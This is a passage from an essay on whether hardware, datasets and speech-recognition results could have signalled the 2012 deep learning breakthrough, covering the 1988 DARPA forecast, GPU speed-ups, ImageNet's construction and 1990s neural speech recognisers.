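DARPA's study measured hardware in connections per second. A connection is one weight, and using it once takes one multiplication and one addition. MIT Lincoln Laboratory listed fourteen machines for simulating neural networks. An IBM PC/AT processed 25,000 connections per second, a Sun workstation 250,000, and a Cray supercomputer 50 million. The fastest was the experimental MX-1/16, which the laboratory favoured and which was projected to reach 120 million. Overall, the study put simulators at roughly 10⁷ connections per second, compared with 10⁹ for a fly and 10¹⁶ for a human.

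The comparison with a fly illustrates that computers were slow, but it doesn't show how fast they had to be. A fly can't label photographs, and nobody knew how much of its computing was relevant to that task.

AlexNet is a better yardstick, though only in hindsight, and it was completely out of reach in 1988. Its first layer has 290,400 units with 363 weights each, so that layer uses about 105 million connections per picture. Training went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. At 10⁷ connections per second, computing the first layer's outputs would have taken about 36 years, not counting learning or the other seven layers. Only two of the fourteen machines could store the network's 60 million weights.

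The study forecast, however, that new technology would reach about 10¹² connections per second within five or six years, using gallium arsenide chips, analogue circuits or even optical devices. At that speed, the 36 years would shrink to about three hours. It also predicted that neural network research would "not face major hardware bottlenecks" in that period, provided that a balanced development programme went ahead.

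Anyone who believed this had reason to expect something like AlexNet by about 1994. But a 2008 graphics card that researchers used in 2010 changed only about 5 × 10⁹ weights per second during training. If each change takes about three multiply-and-add steps, that is nearly 70 times short of 10¹², sixteen years after the forecast should have come true. The comparison is rough, because the study's figure is what special chips might do at their best and the 2010 figure comes from real training. Still, people were already promising fast hardware in 1988, so counting such promises as a signal would have given a false alarm.

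### What happened to the neural network chips

Laboratories did build chips for neural networks. The 1988 study describes work at AT&T, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, as well as Carver Mead's silicon retina at the California Institute of Technology. Analogue chips looked attractive because a resistor could represent a weight, so the chip would need no separate memory for it.

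In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how hardware shapes research, Hooker (2020) writes that some of the chips were promising, but each new version needed custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Hooker adds that the developers lacked shared software, and that Thinking Machines, which made a large parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out.

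Steady progress in ordinary processors made this worse. If a special chip offers four times the value for money of a CPU when its designers start work, and CPUs double in value every 2.32 years, CPUs catch up in less than five years. Hooker notes that a new chip typically takes two or three years to develop, so the customer gets perhaps two years of advantage and then has to rewrite the software.

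In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote that dedicated machine learning hardware "most often ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, unreliable, badly documented and soon obsolete. One of the three had witnessed or taken part in several projects involving such hardware. They saw graphics cards as a way to avoid these problems. Video games had created a mass market for the cards, so neural network researchers didn't have to pay for their development. A high-end card cost $200 to $500, and each new generation ran programs written for the last one.

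### Why graphics chips suit the arithmetic

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. Each unit's weighted sum doesn't depend on the results of other units in the same layer, so a thousand small processors could calculate all the sums at once. Backpropagation mostly does the same kind of arithmetic in the other direction, and the program can also update all the weights in parallel.

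Graphics has a similar structure, because a chip can often compute the colour of one pixel without waiting for the others. A GPU therefore uses most of its transistors for arithmetic, while a CPU uses more of its transistors to store recent data and manage complicated sequences of instructions. The Nvidia GTX 280, a 2008 card, had 240 small processing cores, compared with two or four larger ones in a typical CPU of the time.

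*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, a paper from 2006, describes how to turn each convolutional layer into one large multiplication of two tables of numbers, even though the layer's filters move across the picture. For AlexNet's first layer, the first table would have 3,025 rows, one for each position of the filters, and each row would contain the 363 numbers in that patch of the picture. The second table would have 96 columns, one for each filter. Multiplying them gives all 290,400 outputs. This method stores many pixels more than once, because neighbouring patches overlap, but fast numerical software handles this kind of multiplication especially well.

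GPUs also had a serious weakness, because moving data on and off the card was slow. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was arithmetic. Neural networks can avoid most of this delay because they use the same weights for every example. The program keeps the weights on the card and sends the examples over in large groups.

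### From three times faster to seventy

The early results were modest. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. With 1,000 units in the middle layer, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their own program on a CPU. But Intel's optimised software made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, so the card was then only 1.5 times as fast as the CPU. With only 200 units, the CPU was faster. An ATI card was seven times as fast but used only 24 bits per number. Backpropagation makes many tiny changes to the weights, and this precision was too low to add them up properly, so the trained network made about twice as many errors.

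A sceptic could reasonably have ignored GPUs in 2005 based on these numbers. The same paper made a more useful forecast, in which Steinkraus and colleagues expected the GPU's advantage to grow with every generation because GPU speed was increasing faster than CPU speed. The most recent upgrade had already doubled that advantage.

GPUs were also hard to program. Until 2007, a researcher had to write a calculation as a series of drawing operations, and even this two-layer network needed about twenty small programs for colouring pixels. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let people program its chips in a language similar to C.

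Two years later the gains were much larger. Raina and colleagues, at Stanford University, trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples. They compared a GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running highly optimised software, which made the test fairer than most. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast on their smallest network and 72.6 times as fast on the largest. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU instead of a day and a half. One version of the paper gives the gain as "up to 70 times", while the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 55. The difference hardly matters, because the gain depended heavily on the size and type of network. The GPU was about ten times as fast on a design in which each unit received input from only a small patch of the image.

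Raina and colleagues list four recent deep belief networks with between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. Using a graphics card, they could train one with about 100 million weights in around a day, where a CPU would have needed several weeks. Readers of the paper therefore knew by 2009 that a single card could train a network with more weights than AlexNet would have.

Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, came even closer to describing what would happen. They made the training of convolutional networks about a hundred times faster and said this would allow researchers to apply the networks to large sets of high-resolution natural images, as AlexNet did three years later.

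| Year | Work | Type of network | GPU speed compared with a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Steinkraus and colleagues | Two layers | 3.3 times (1.5 against Intel's software) |
| 2009 | Raina and colleagues | Deep belief network | About 10 to 73 times |
| 2009 | Scherer and Behnke | Convolutional | About 100 times |

### Testing whether the old method only needed more computing

The most informative experiment came from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) tested whether ordinary backpropagation alone could train a deep network. Many researchers doubted it, because the correction to an early layer depends on a product with a factor for each later layer, so it can shrink exponentially as layers are added. Most successful deep networks had either been convolutional or had learned their layers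 one at a time without labels before the main training.

But perhaps plain deep networks only needed more training time. This was almost impossible to check on a CPU, because training a large network could take weeks or months. A GTX 280 GPU ran the main calculations 40 times as fast. The team also distorted the 60,000 training digits slightly before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

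| Weights (millions) | Layers of units after the input | Training time (hours) | Errors on 10,000 test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| 3.3 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| 6.7 | 5 | 67 | 41 |
| 12.1 | 6 | 115 | 35 |
| 8.9 | 10 | 108 | 44 |

The previous best published systems had made 39 and 40 errors, and making four fewer than the better one could easily be luck. More importantly, a method from the 1980s, with no new learning algorithm, did at least as well as the complicated methods that had replaced it. Bigger networks also did better, except that the network with the most layers, which had 8.9 million weights, made more errors than the one with 6.7 million. Without the GPU, training the best network would have taken about half a year instead of five days.

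Evidence like this could distinguish between the two explanations for the earlier revivals. If neural networks had failed because backpropagation was a bad method, more computing should not have made it work, but on digit recognition it did. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. They overstated the pace, though, claiming that computing per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. A doubling every 2.32 years gives a factor of about 20.

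The next year, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved beyond digits. Their paper *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011) reported the best published results on two small object recognition benchmarks, using convolutional networks on GPUs. The error rate on CIFAR-10, one of the two, was still 19.5%, so the problem was far from solved. In March 2011, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that GPUs were more than 50 times faster than CPUs, with up to 7.5 billion weight changes per second.

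If training changes each of 60 million weights once per picture, 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures take about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ changes, or ten days at 7.5 billion changes per second. The estimate uses AlexNet's size and number of passes, which nobody outside Toronto could have known, and it is too simple for a convolutional network, which uses many of its weights hundreds of times per picture. But even a forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten would have predicted a few months, not decades.

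### How long would AlexNet have taken in 1995?

A similar estimate works for the earlier revivals. If computing per dollar doubled every 2.32 years, a dollar bought about 2^(16/2.32) ≈ 120 times less computing in 1995 than in 2011. AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken nearly two years on 1995 hardware of the same price.

The two-year estimate is still too low, because it assumes that the chips available in 1995 suited the job as well as GPUs do. If a CPU gives a fortieth of a GPU's speed for the same money, the estimate rises to about 70 years.

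| Estimate for one AlexNet, spending the same money | 1988 | 1995 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only the change in price-performance | About 15 years | Nearly 2 years | 5–6 days |
| Using CPUs instead of GPUs | About 580 years | About 70 years | About 7 months |

These figures depend on the assumed doubling time. With Nordhaus's 1.6 years, the estimate for 1995 would rise from nearly two years to about fifteen. With 4.4 years, the slowest estimate on Epoch AI's list, it would be about ten weeks, or more than seven years without GPUs. The factor of 40 compares chips, so using it as a comparison per dollar assumes that the chips cost about the same.

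A rich laboratory in 1995 could have spent far more on hardware than the price of two graphics cards. A hundred times the money would have cut the 70 years to about eight months at best, because computers in a cluster lose time sending one another their results. Cireşan and colleagues give this delay as a reason why clusters were no solution even in 2010. One training run was also not enough. Krizhevsky spent a year making adjustments, which was time for more than sixty runs of five or six days. A researcher who had to wait eight months for each result could never have completed the same process.

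The level of computing therefore distinguished 2011 from 1988 and 1995. It also meets a harder test, because somebody had a reason before the cut-off date to say how much was enough. Raina and colleagues had trained networks of the right size, and Scherer and Behnke had named the right kind of task. The two papers show only that researchers could now test whether such a network would recognise objects better than its rivals.

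### Would neural networks gain more than their rivals?

Cheap GPUs favoured neural networks only if neural networks could make better use of them than other methods could. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues thought neural networks could. They ruled out several other methods for GPUs, including support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, because these methods needed to fetch too much data from memory.

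This was a good reason at the time, but it didn't last. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer published a fast support vector machine for GPUs in 2008, and the Amsterdam team used one in the 2011 ImageNet contest. Raina and colleagues also point out that linear support vector machines were easy to divide between the cores of an ordinary CPU, while their own networks were not. This mattered because processor clock speeds had begun to hit a limit, and most further gains were coming from adding cores.

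A better argument is that neural networks could make more use of the extra computing than systems with hand-designed features. In a hand-designed system, a faster chip finishes the same measurements sooner. It may also allow more measurements or more training images, but engineers still have to decide what to measure. With a neural network, researchers can add units and layers and let the program learn more features. The results on digits suggested that this reduced errors.

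That argument was available in 2010, and it is probably the best reason a forecaster had to connect GPUs with neural networks in particular, but it was far from conclusive. Digits are small and simple, and a network that improves from 49 errors to 35 on them might not improve at all on photographs. Distorting the digits had also provided an almost unlimited supply of training examples, whereas stretching a photograph of one leopard does not produce a photograph of a different leopard.

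### The hardware lottery as a forecast

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lost out for a long time. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs handled large matrix multiplications badly because data had to pass through a narrow channel between the processor and its memory. Then, in what she calls a "hardware fluke", researchers gained a cheap parallel chip, the GPU, which had been developed for video games.

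The estimates above support this argument's explanation of the delay. If a single run would have taken decades in 1995, the failure to produce an AlexNet is very weak evidence about the quality of the idea. The argument is less convincing as a complete explanation of why researchers preferred other methods, because computers were already fast enough for the small problems on which neural networks had only tied with simpler classifiers.

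The hardware lottery is a weak basis for forecasting because, like the "too early" view of the revivals, it fits almost any unsuccessful idea. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and that there are few cases to learn from. Anyone who had combined the 1988 study's hardware forecast with its claim that better machines were needed would have predicted a breakthrough almost twenty years too early.

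The argument is more useful if it also requires that the idea has already worked on problems small enough for existing computers, and that the new hardware is on sale, with measured results for that idea. Neural networks met the first requirement in the 1990s, when they read cheques, but met the second only around 2009. A forecaster who applied both requirements would have ignored the chips promised in 1988 and paid attention to the GTX 280 graphics card.

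Cheaper computing and GPUs did not show when the breakthrough would come. Hooker stresses that a breakthrough usually needs several things to go right at once, and that missing any one of them is enough to prevent it. Suitable hardware was on sale and the main speed-ups were public by the end of 2009, nearly three years before AlexNet won. Hand-designed features still won the ImageNet contests in 2010 and 2011, so anyone who had taken the hardware and speed-ups as a sign of immediate change in computer vision would have been wrong.

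## Did the growth of labelled datasets give a warning?

According to the "too early" view of the revivals, neural networks lacked both labelled data and computing power. Computing power per dollar grew at a roughly steady rate for decades, but labelled photographs stayed scarce until 2009, when a group at Princeton University released more than three million.

### How large the datasets were

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the database, compared it with existing image collections. Russakovsky and colleagues give exact counts for PASCAL VOC and the ImageNet contest, and Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* dates the full database of 14 million images to 2010.

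| Dataset | Year | Images | Categories | Images per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits (LeCun's training set) | 1989 | 7,291 | 10 | 730 |
| MNIST digits (training set) | 1998 | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Caltech-101 | 2004 | About 9,000 | 101 | 90 |
| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million, unchecked | About 80,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, first version | 2009 | 3.2 million | 5,247 | 610 |
| PASCAL VOC | 2010 | 19,737 | 20 | 990 |
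| ImageNet, full database | 2010 | Over 14 million | About 22,000 | 650 |
| ImageNet contest (training set) | 2010 | 1,261,406 | 1,000 | 1,260 |

The growth rates below leave out Tiny Images, by far the largest dataset by image count, because its labels were very weak. Its makers typed words into image search engines and kept whatever came back, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues estimated that 10–25% of the images were possibly correct. That would still be 8 to 20 million, but nobody knew which ones.

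| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits, 1989 | MNIST, 1998 | 8 times | 3 years |
| Caltech-101, 2004 | PASCAL VOC, 2010 | 2.2 times | 5.3 years |
| Caltech-101, 2004 | ImageNet, 2009 | 360 times | 7 months |
| ImageNet, 2009 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4.4 times | 6 months |
| Postal digits, 1989 | ImageNet contest, 2010 | 173 times | 2.8 years |

The growth rate of labelled photograph datasets clearly changed before 2012, but the change is less obvious over the whole period since 1989, when other kinds of image are included. Extending the growth rate from 1989 to 1998 forward to 2010 would have predicted a dataset of about a million images, close to the size of the contest's training set. That match would have been mostly luck, because the extrapolation treats small grey digits and photographs as equivalent, and because no checked dataset in the table exceeded 60,000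 images between 1998 and 2009. One project then raised the maximum to the size that the earlier growth rate predicted. A single project is hardly a trend, but it was publicly visible more than two years before the cut-off date.

Labelled datasets grew mostly by adding categories, and this affected which methods could benefit. The number of images per category hardly grew. MNIST had more examples of each digit than the ImageNet contest had of each object.

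### Why a large network needs many examples

If a training set contains ten photographs of leopards and eight show the animal in long grass, a network can reduce its training error by treating grass as a sign of a leopard. It will then mislabel a leopard on a rock. With a thousand leopards photographed in many places, the same shortcut gives many wrong answers during training, so backpropagation weakens it.

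A network with more adjustable weights can find more of these shortcuts, including ones that pick out individual pictures. Curve fitting is the simplest version of the problem. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, so a perfect fit to those ten is no evidence about where an eleventh will fall. This is called overfitting, and the usual remedies are fewer weights or more examples.

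| Network | Weights | Training images | Weights per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit network, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 | 1.3 |
| Cireşan's best digit network, 2010 | 12.1 million | 60,000 | 200 |
| AlexNet | 60 million | 1.2 million | 50 |
| A network of AlexNet's size on Caltech-101 | 60 million | 9,000 | 6,700 |

Even 1.2 million images were too few to prevent overfitting in a network with 60 million weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains this by counting bits. Choosing one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so all the labels together supply about 12 million bits. Krizhevsky and his co-authors therefore enlarged the training set. They shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224-by-224 pieces of it and their mirror images, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. These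 versions are very similar, so they add much less information than 2,048 new photographs would. But the paper reports that without them, overfitting would have required much smaller networks.

ImageNet was therefore big enough for a network of this size only with some help. The older photo datasets were about a hundred times too small.

### How Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "German shepherd" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "carnivore". Her team entered the words for each category into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the category above and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per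 category. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check the images.

*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a set of slides on the project's history, describes two failed attempts to organise the checking. The first relied on students. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three checks per image and two images a second, the work would have taken one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without sleep. The second let a program do some of the selection. The group dropped this because a dataset selected by a program could be no better than the best programs of the time, which would have defeated its purpose.

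The third attempt used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. By 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries had taken part. Each worker saw a definition and a set of images and marked the images that matched. Workers disagreed more about some categories than others, so Deng and colleagues first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category and calculated how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The program then collected votes on each remaining image until they were reliable enough. Independent checkers examined a sample of the categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correct.

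Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argues that building such a dataset would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. The labelling alone might have been affordable in 1995. A set the size of the contest's needs about 12.6 million candidate images, and checking each one three times, at two checks a second, would take some 5,000 hours. At the $10 an hour Li had planned to pay students, that comes to about $50,000. People would work more slowly, but a military research programme could have afforded even ten times that amount. Finding 12.6 million varied photographs to check would have been harder. In 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr alone had more than 3 billion, and nothing comparable existed during either revival.

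### How researchers received it

In the usual account, hardly anyone cared about ImageNet. Understanding AI, drawing on Li's memoir, reports that a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". In 2009 the computer vision conference CVPR gave ImageNet a poster rather than a talk, which she found an anticlimax. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on the project as a student, recalls in Princeton Engineering's account that prestige came from building models, and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be interesting.

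All these recollections date from after 2012, when having been doubted had become flattering, and the poster is weak evidence of doubt. ML Anthology's *CVPR 2009* lists 382 papers at that year's conference. The organisers recorded 59 talks and 379 posters for 2011, when the conference was of similar size. If the proportions were similar in 2009, about six out of seven accepted papers were presented as posters, so ImageNet was treated like most of them.

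The number of contest entries is a better measure of interest. Li and Deng count 35 entries in 2010, and Understanding AI reports that the 2011 contest attracted fewer, although the world's largest set of checked photographs was free to download. A forecaster who judged ImageNet's importance by how vision researchers behaved would have concluded that it was useful but nothing special.

### Rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network

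Researchers can directly test how much a shortage of data held back the early networks. In 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the convolutional network that LeCun's group had trained on postal digits in 1989. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and took images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original training went through the 7,291 digits 23 times and took three days on a Sun workstation, compared with about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

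The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy randomly selected the same number of MNIST digits for training and another 2,007 for testing, and shrank them to the original size. His copy of the network made somewhat fewer errors than the original, perhaps because the digits were different or because he had to guess some details of the design.

| Version | Training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
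|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| Copy with newer methods | 7,291 | 32 |
| Copy with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| Copy with both | 50,000 | 24 |

Seven times as much data removed about a third of the errors, and newer methods removed about 60%. This seems to favour better methods over more data, but the two are hard to separate. Karpathy first changed the loss function and used a newer weight-update rule, which cut the errors from 82 to 72. Shifting the digits by up to one pixel during training then cut them to 43. This was the largest single gain, and it effectively created extra examples from old ones. Dropout and the max(0, x) function accounted for the rest, so the two biggest improvements both countered overfitting.

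The experiment supports the view that the 1989 network had too little data, even though it had only 1.3 weights per image, but it also suggests that data was only part of the problem. In practice, LeCun's group could limit the errors by letting the machine refuse to read some digits. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989) reports an error rate of 1% on postal digits when the machine could refuse about 9% of them.

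Karpathy's results could not have served as a signal, because they came ten years after AlexNet. But a forecaster in 2011 could have run the data half of his experiment, because MNIST had been available since 1998. Simard and colleagues had already advised in 2003 that training sets should be as large as possible.

### Would neural networks gain more than their rivals?

Every method could use the new data. The first experiments on ImageNet, by Deng and colleagues, did not involve neural networks and showed the value of good data and hand-designed features. In one, they recognised animals by finding the 100 most similar pictures in ImageNet and counting their labels as votes. This worked better with checked images than with raw search results. A method that compared hand-designed SIFT descriptors from full-size images did better still.

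Hand-designed features also won the contests of 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. Dotan and Milli point out that nobody entered a deep learning model in either year, so the contests had tested the million labelled photographs only with older methods. A forecaster who checked the entries should have treated it as an open question whether large datasets would help neural networks, even though two years without a jump looks like decent evidence that data was not the main obstacle.

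Neural networks did not always have more weights to adjust than competing systems, so their number of weights was a bad reason to expect them to gain more from larger datasets. Oxford's 2012 system described each picture with about 270,000 numbers and learned a separate weight for each number in each of the 1,000 categories. This made about 270 million weights, more than four times as many as AlexNet had.

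A better argument is that new labels could improve more of a convolutional network than of a system with fixed features. In a design like Oxford's, a new labelled photograph of a teapot could improve only the final classifiers, while in a convolutional network it also adjusts the filters that every category uses. A network can therefore learn about edges, fur or wheels from all 1.2 million images, even if it has only about a thousand of each object. ImageNet had grown mainly by adding categories, which a network could use to improve its filters and a system with fixed features mostly could not.

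Anyone could have made that argument in 2011, and at least one person believed something like it. Hsu writes that Sutskever expected neural networks to keep improving with more data, and saw ImageNet as the opportunity to show it. But it was still only an argument, because the published evidence that networks benefited from more examples came largely from digits. Nor did that evidence show that other methods would benefit less.

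It was also hard to say how much data was enough. Cireşan's digit network had succeeded with 200 weights per image. At that ratio, the contest's images could support a network of 250 million weights, while Caltech-101 could support fewer than two million. At the ratio of LeCun's 1989 network, 60 million weights would need about 45 million images, three times as many as ImageNet contained. A forecaster could reasonably have said that ImageNet was the first collection of checked photographs on which a very large network might succeed. Nobody could have said that of any collection in 1988 or 1995, so this signal separates 2011 from the earlier revivals, and it concerns vision directly. However, it is a stronger reason to expect some jump in image recognition than to expect that neural networks would produce it.

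A fairly simple experiment would have helped to settle the matter. Researchers could have trained a convolutional network and a system with hand-designed features on a tenth of the contest's images, then a third, then all of them, and compared how fast the error rates fell. The images and suitable graphics cards were available from 2010. The closest work to this was what Krizhevsky began in Toronto in 2011, but outsiders saw no results from it until 2012.

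## Did success in speech recognition give a warning?

Neural networks did well on speech during both earlier revivals, so success in speech alone would have wrongly suggested a coming breakthrough in 1988 and again in 1995. The speech results of 2009 to 2011 were a useful warning only if people could have noticed at the time that they were different. They differed more in the quality of the systems that the networks beat than in the size of the improvements.

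### The standard recogniser

From the 1980s until about 2010, most speech recognisers had the same basic design. The program cut a recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and described each slice with a few dozen numbers, often 39. Engineers had chosen these numbers to keep the differences between speech sounds and discard the rest, so the numbers were the equivalent of hand-designed features in vision.

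A hidden Markov model handled the order of the sounds by treating each word as a chain of states. "Bad", for example, has three phones (speech sounds), and if each has a beginning, a middle and an end, the chain has nine states. At each slice of audio, the model either stays in the same state or moves to the next, so one chain can fit both a slow "bad" and a quick one. The states are hidden because the program receives only the sound and has to infer which state produced it.

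The program also needs a score for how well each slice x fits each state q. A Gaussian mixture supplied this:

p(x|q) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + …

Each N is a bell curve in 39 dimensions, and the c's are weights that add up to one. The formula uses several bell curves because people pronounce the same sound in different ways. The recogniser multiplies the scores along a path through the states by the probabilities of the moves between states and the probability of the words. It chooses the words with the highest product.

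Gaussian mixtures were easy to train, and a cluster of computers could share the work. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) illustrate the main weakness of these mixtures with points lying close to the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model can describe these points with a few numbers, but a mixture has to cover the whole surface with small blobs. They argue that speech is similar, because a few moving parts of the mouth and throat produce all the measurements. Mixtures also gained little from using several neighbouring slices of sound at once, because the usual kind treats its inputs as uncorrelated.

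A neural network could replace the mixture without changing the rest of the recogniser. It takes in a slice, usually with its neighbours, and outputs the probability of each state given the sound, p(q|x). The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, p(x|q), which comes from Bayes' rule:

p(x|q) = p(q|x) · p(x) / p(q)

The term p(x) is the same for all the words the program compares, so the program can ignore it and divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose silence makes up 20% of all slices and the middle of a "z" 0.1%. If the network gives silence a probability of 30% and the "z" state 10%, the scores are 1.5 and 100, so the sound fits "z" far better.

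### The first wave of results

Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, including Hinton, reported the most striking early result in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1989). They trained networks to tell apart the consonants "b", "d" and "g" in Japanese words. Three professional announcers each read 5,240 words in a soundproof booth, and the team trained a separate network for each speaker on half of the words. The networks misidentified 1.5% of 1,946 consonants from the other half, compared with 6.3% for the best of the team's hidden Markov models.

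The design was closely related to the convolutional network. It had eight small filters, each covering 30 milliseconds, that moved along the recording instead of across a picture. The network had only about 500 different weights, but training it took days on a four-processor supercomputer, while training the hidden Markov model took about an hour on a much more ordinary machine.

Waibel and his co-authors noted that the two systems used different measurements of the sound, so nobody knew how much of the gain came from the network. They also wrote that earlier comparisons had been mixed, with some networks matching existing methods and others doing worse. The vowel classifier from Lincoln Laboratory had only tied with its rivals. A bigger problem was that people had already found the consonants by hand, so the network never had to pick them out of continuous speech. Sawai, Waibel and colleagues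 soon began extending the method to all the sounds of Japanese in *Parallelism, Hierarchy, Scaling in Time-Delay Neural Networks for Spotting Phonemes and CV-Syllables* (1989).

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan worked on whole sentences, using what they called a hybrid, a network inside a hidden Markov model, as described above. In *Connectionist Approaches to the Use of Markov Models for Speech Recognition* (1990), they and Wooters tested it on DARPA's Resource Management recordings, which have a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. They trained on 400 sentences from each speaker and tested on 100 others. Across 11 speakers, the share of words recognised, after subtracting wrongly added words, rose from 52.2% to 65.4%, which means 28% fewer errors.

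They had kept the baseline very simple to isolate the effect of the network. It had one state per phone and no language model, and they said a similar earlier system was not state of the art. Their network was also simple. Despite its name, "multilayer perceptron", it had no middle layer, because networks without one did better on this task. So the improvement did not come from the multilayer learning that had started the late-1980s revival.

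At Cambridge University, Tony Robinson used recurrent networks, which retain information about earlier sounds by feeding some of their output back in as input for the next slice. Robinson and Fallside (1990), in *A Recurrent Error Propagation Network Speech Recognition System*, trained one on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences with every phone labelled. By 1994 Robinson's error rate on TIMIT phones was 26.1%. A standard hidden Markov model still had an error rate of 27.3% in a 2009 comparison, so the network made about 4% fewer errors. Niles (1991), in *TIMIT phoneme recognition using an HMM-derived recurrent neural network*, found gains of 2% to 15%, depending on the type of sound, when classifying phones whose boundaries were already known.

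Robinson's approach went well beyond single sounds, and the systems built on it show that the first wave was not limited to toy problems. *A Real-Time Recurrent Error Propagation Network Word Recognition System* (Robinson, 1992) describes a recogniser for the Resource Management task that ran in real time on a workstation with an extra signal-processing board. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) describes its successor, Abbot, which took part in a US government benchmark of sentences from the Wall Street Journal in November 1993. *Connectionist Acoustic Modelling in the Abbot System* (Cook, Robinson and Christie) reports tests of Abbot with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and in 1996 a version entered an evaluation on television and radio news.

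### Why the networks of the 1990s did not take over

The best evidence comes from Decipher, a strong recogniser built by the research institute SRI. Researchers first added a neural network to a simplified version, which cut its word error rate on one set of Resource Management sentences from 11.0% to 5.8%. But the full version, without a network, had an error rate of only 3.8% on the same sentences.

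The full version was better because it took account of context. The "a" in "bad" sounds different from the "a" in "cat" because the mouth is moving between different consonants. The simplified version had 69 phone models, while the full one had over 3,000 models of phones in particular contexts. A network with a separate output for each of the 3,000 would have been too big to train, so the researchers kept to 69 outputs.

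Averaged over three sets of 300 sentences, the network alone had an error rate of 8.7%, the full Decipher 7.0%, and a blend of the two 5.5%. The blend made about a fifth fewer errors than Decipher, a strong standard system. *Context Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation*, a later paper from SRI, describes a more efficient way to give a network some information about context, which cut its errors by another 28% on average. If that gain applied to all three sets, the network alone would have had an error rate of about 6.3%, slightly lower than Decipher's.

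This was decent progress, but Hinton and colleagues conclude that the benefits of networks with a single middle layer were too small to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures. Speech groups instead used networks mainly to compute extra features for the mixtures.

More computing might have changed this, but the necessary amount was not available. Decipher's network had about 300,000 weights and learned from 1.5 million slices of speech. Five passes through the data took one to two days on a special 16-processor machine about a hundred times as fast as an ordinary workstation. The network that did well on telephone speech in 2011 had 45 million weights and over 100 million slices. One pass through its data takes roughly 11,000 times as many weight changes as one pass did for Decipher, which would have taken the special machine six to twelve years.

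The designs also had problems of their own. Li Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, recall that recurrent networks fell out of favour because they were hard to train. They also suggest that networks like Waibel's should have shared weights across neighbouring frequencies rather than across time, because the same sound is higher or lower in different people's voices. Sharing weights across time helps with sounds that come early or late, but the hidden Markov model already dealt with that. Both explanations come from 2013, so a forecaster could not have relied on them in 2011.

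### TIMIT again, in 2009

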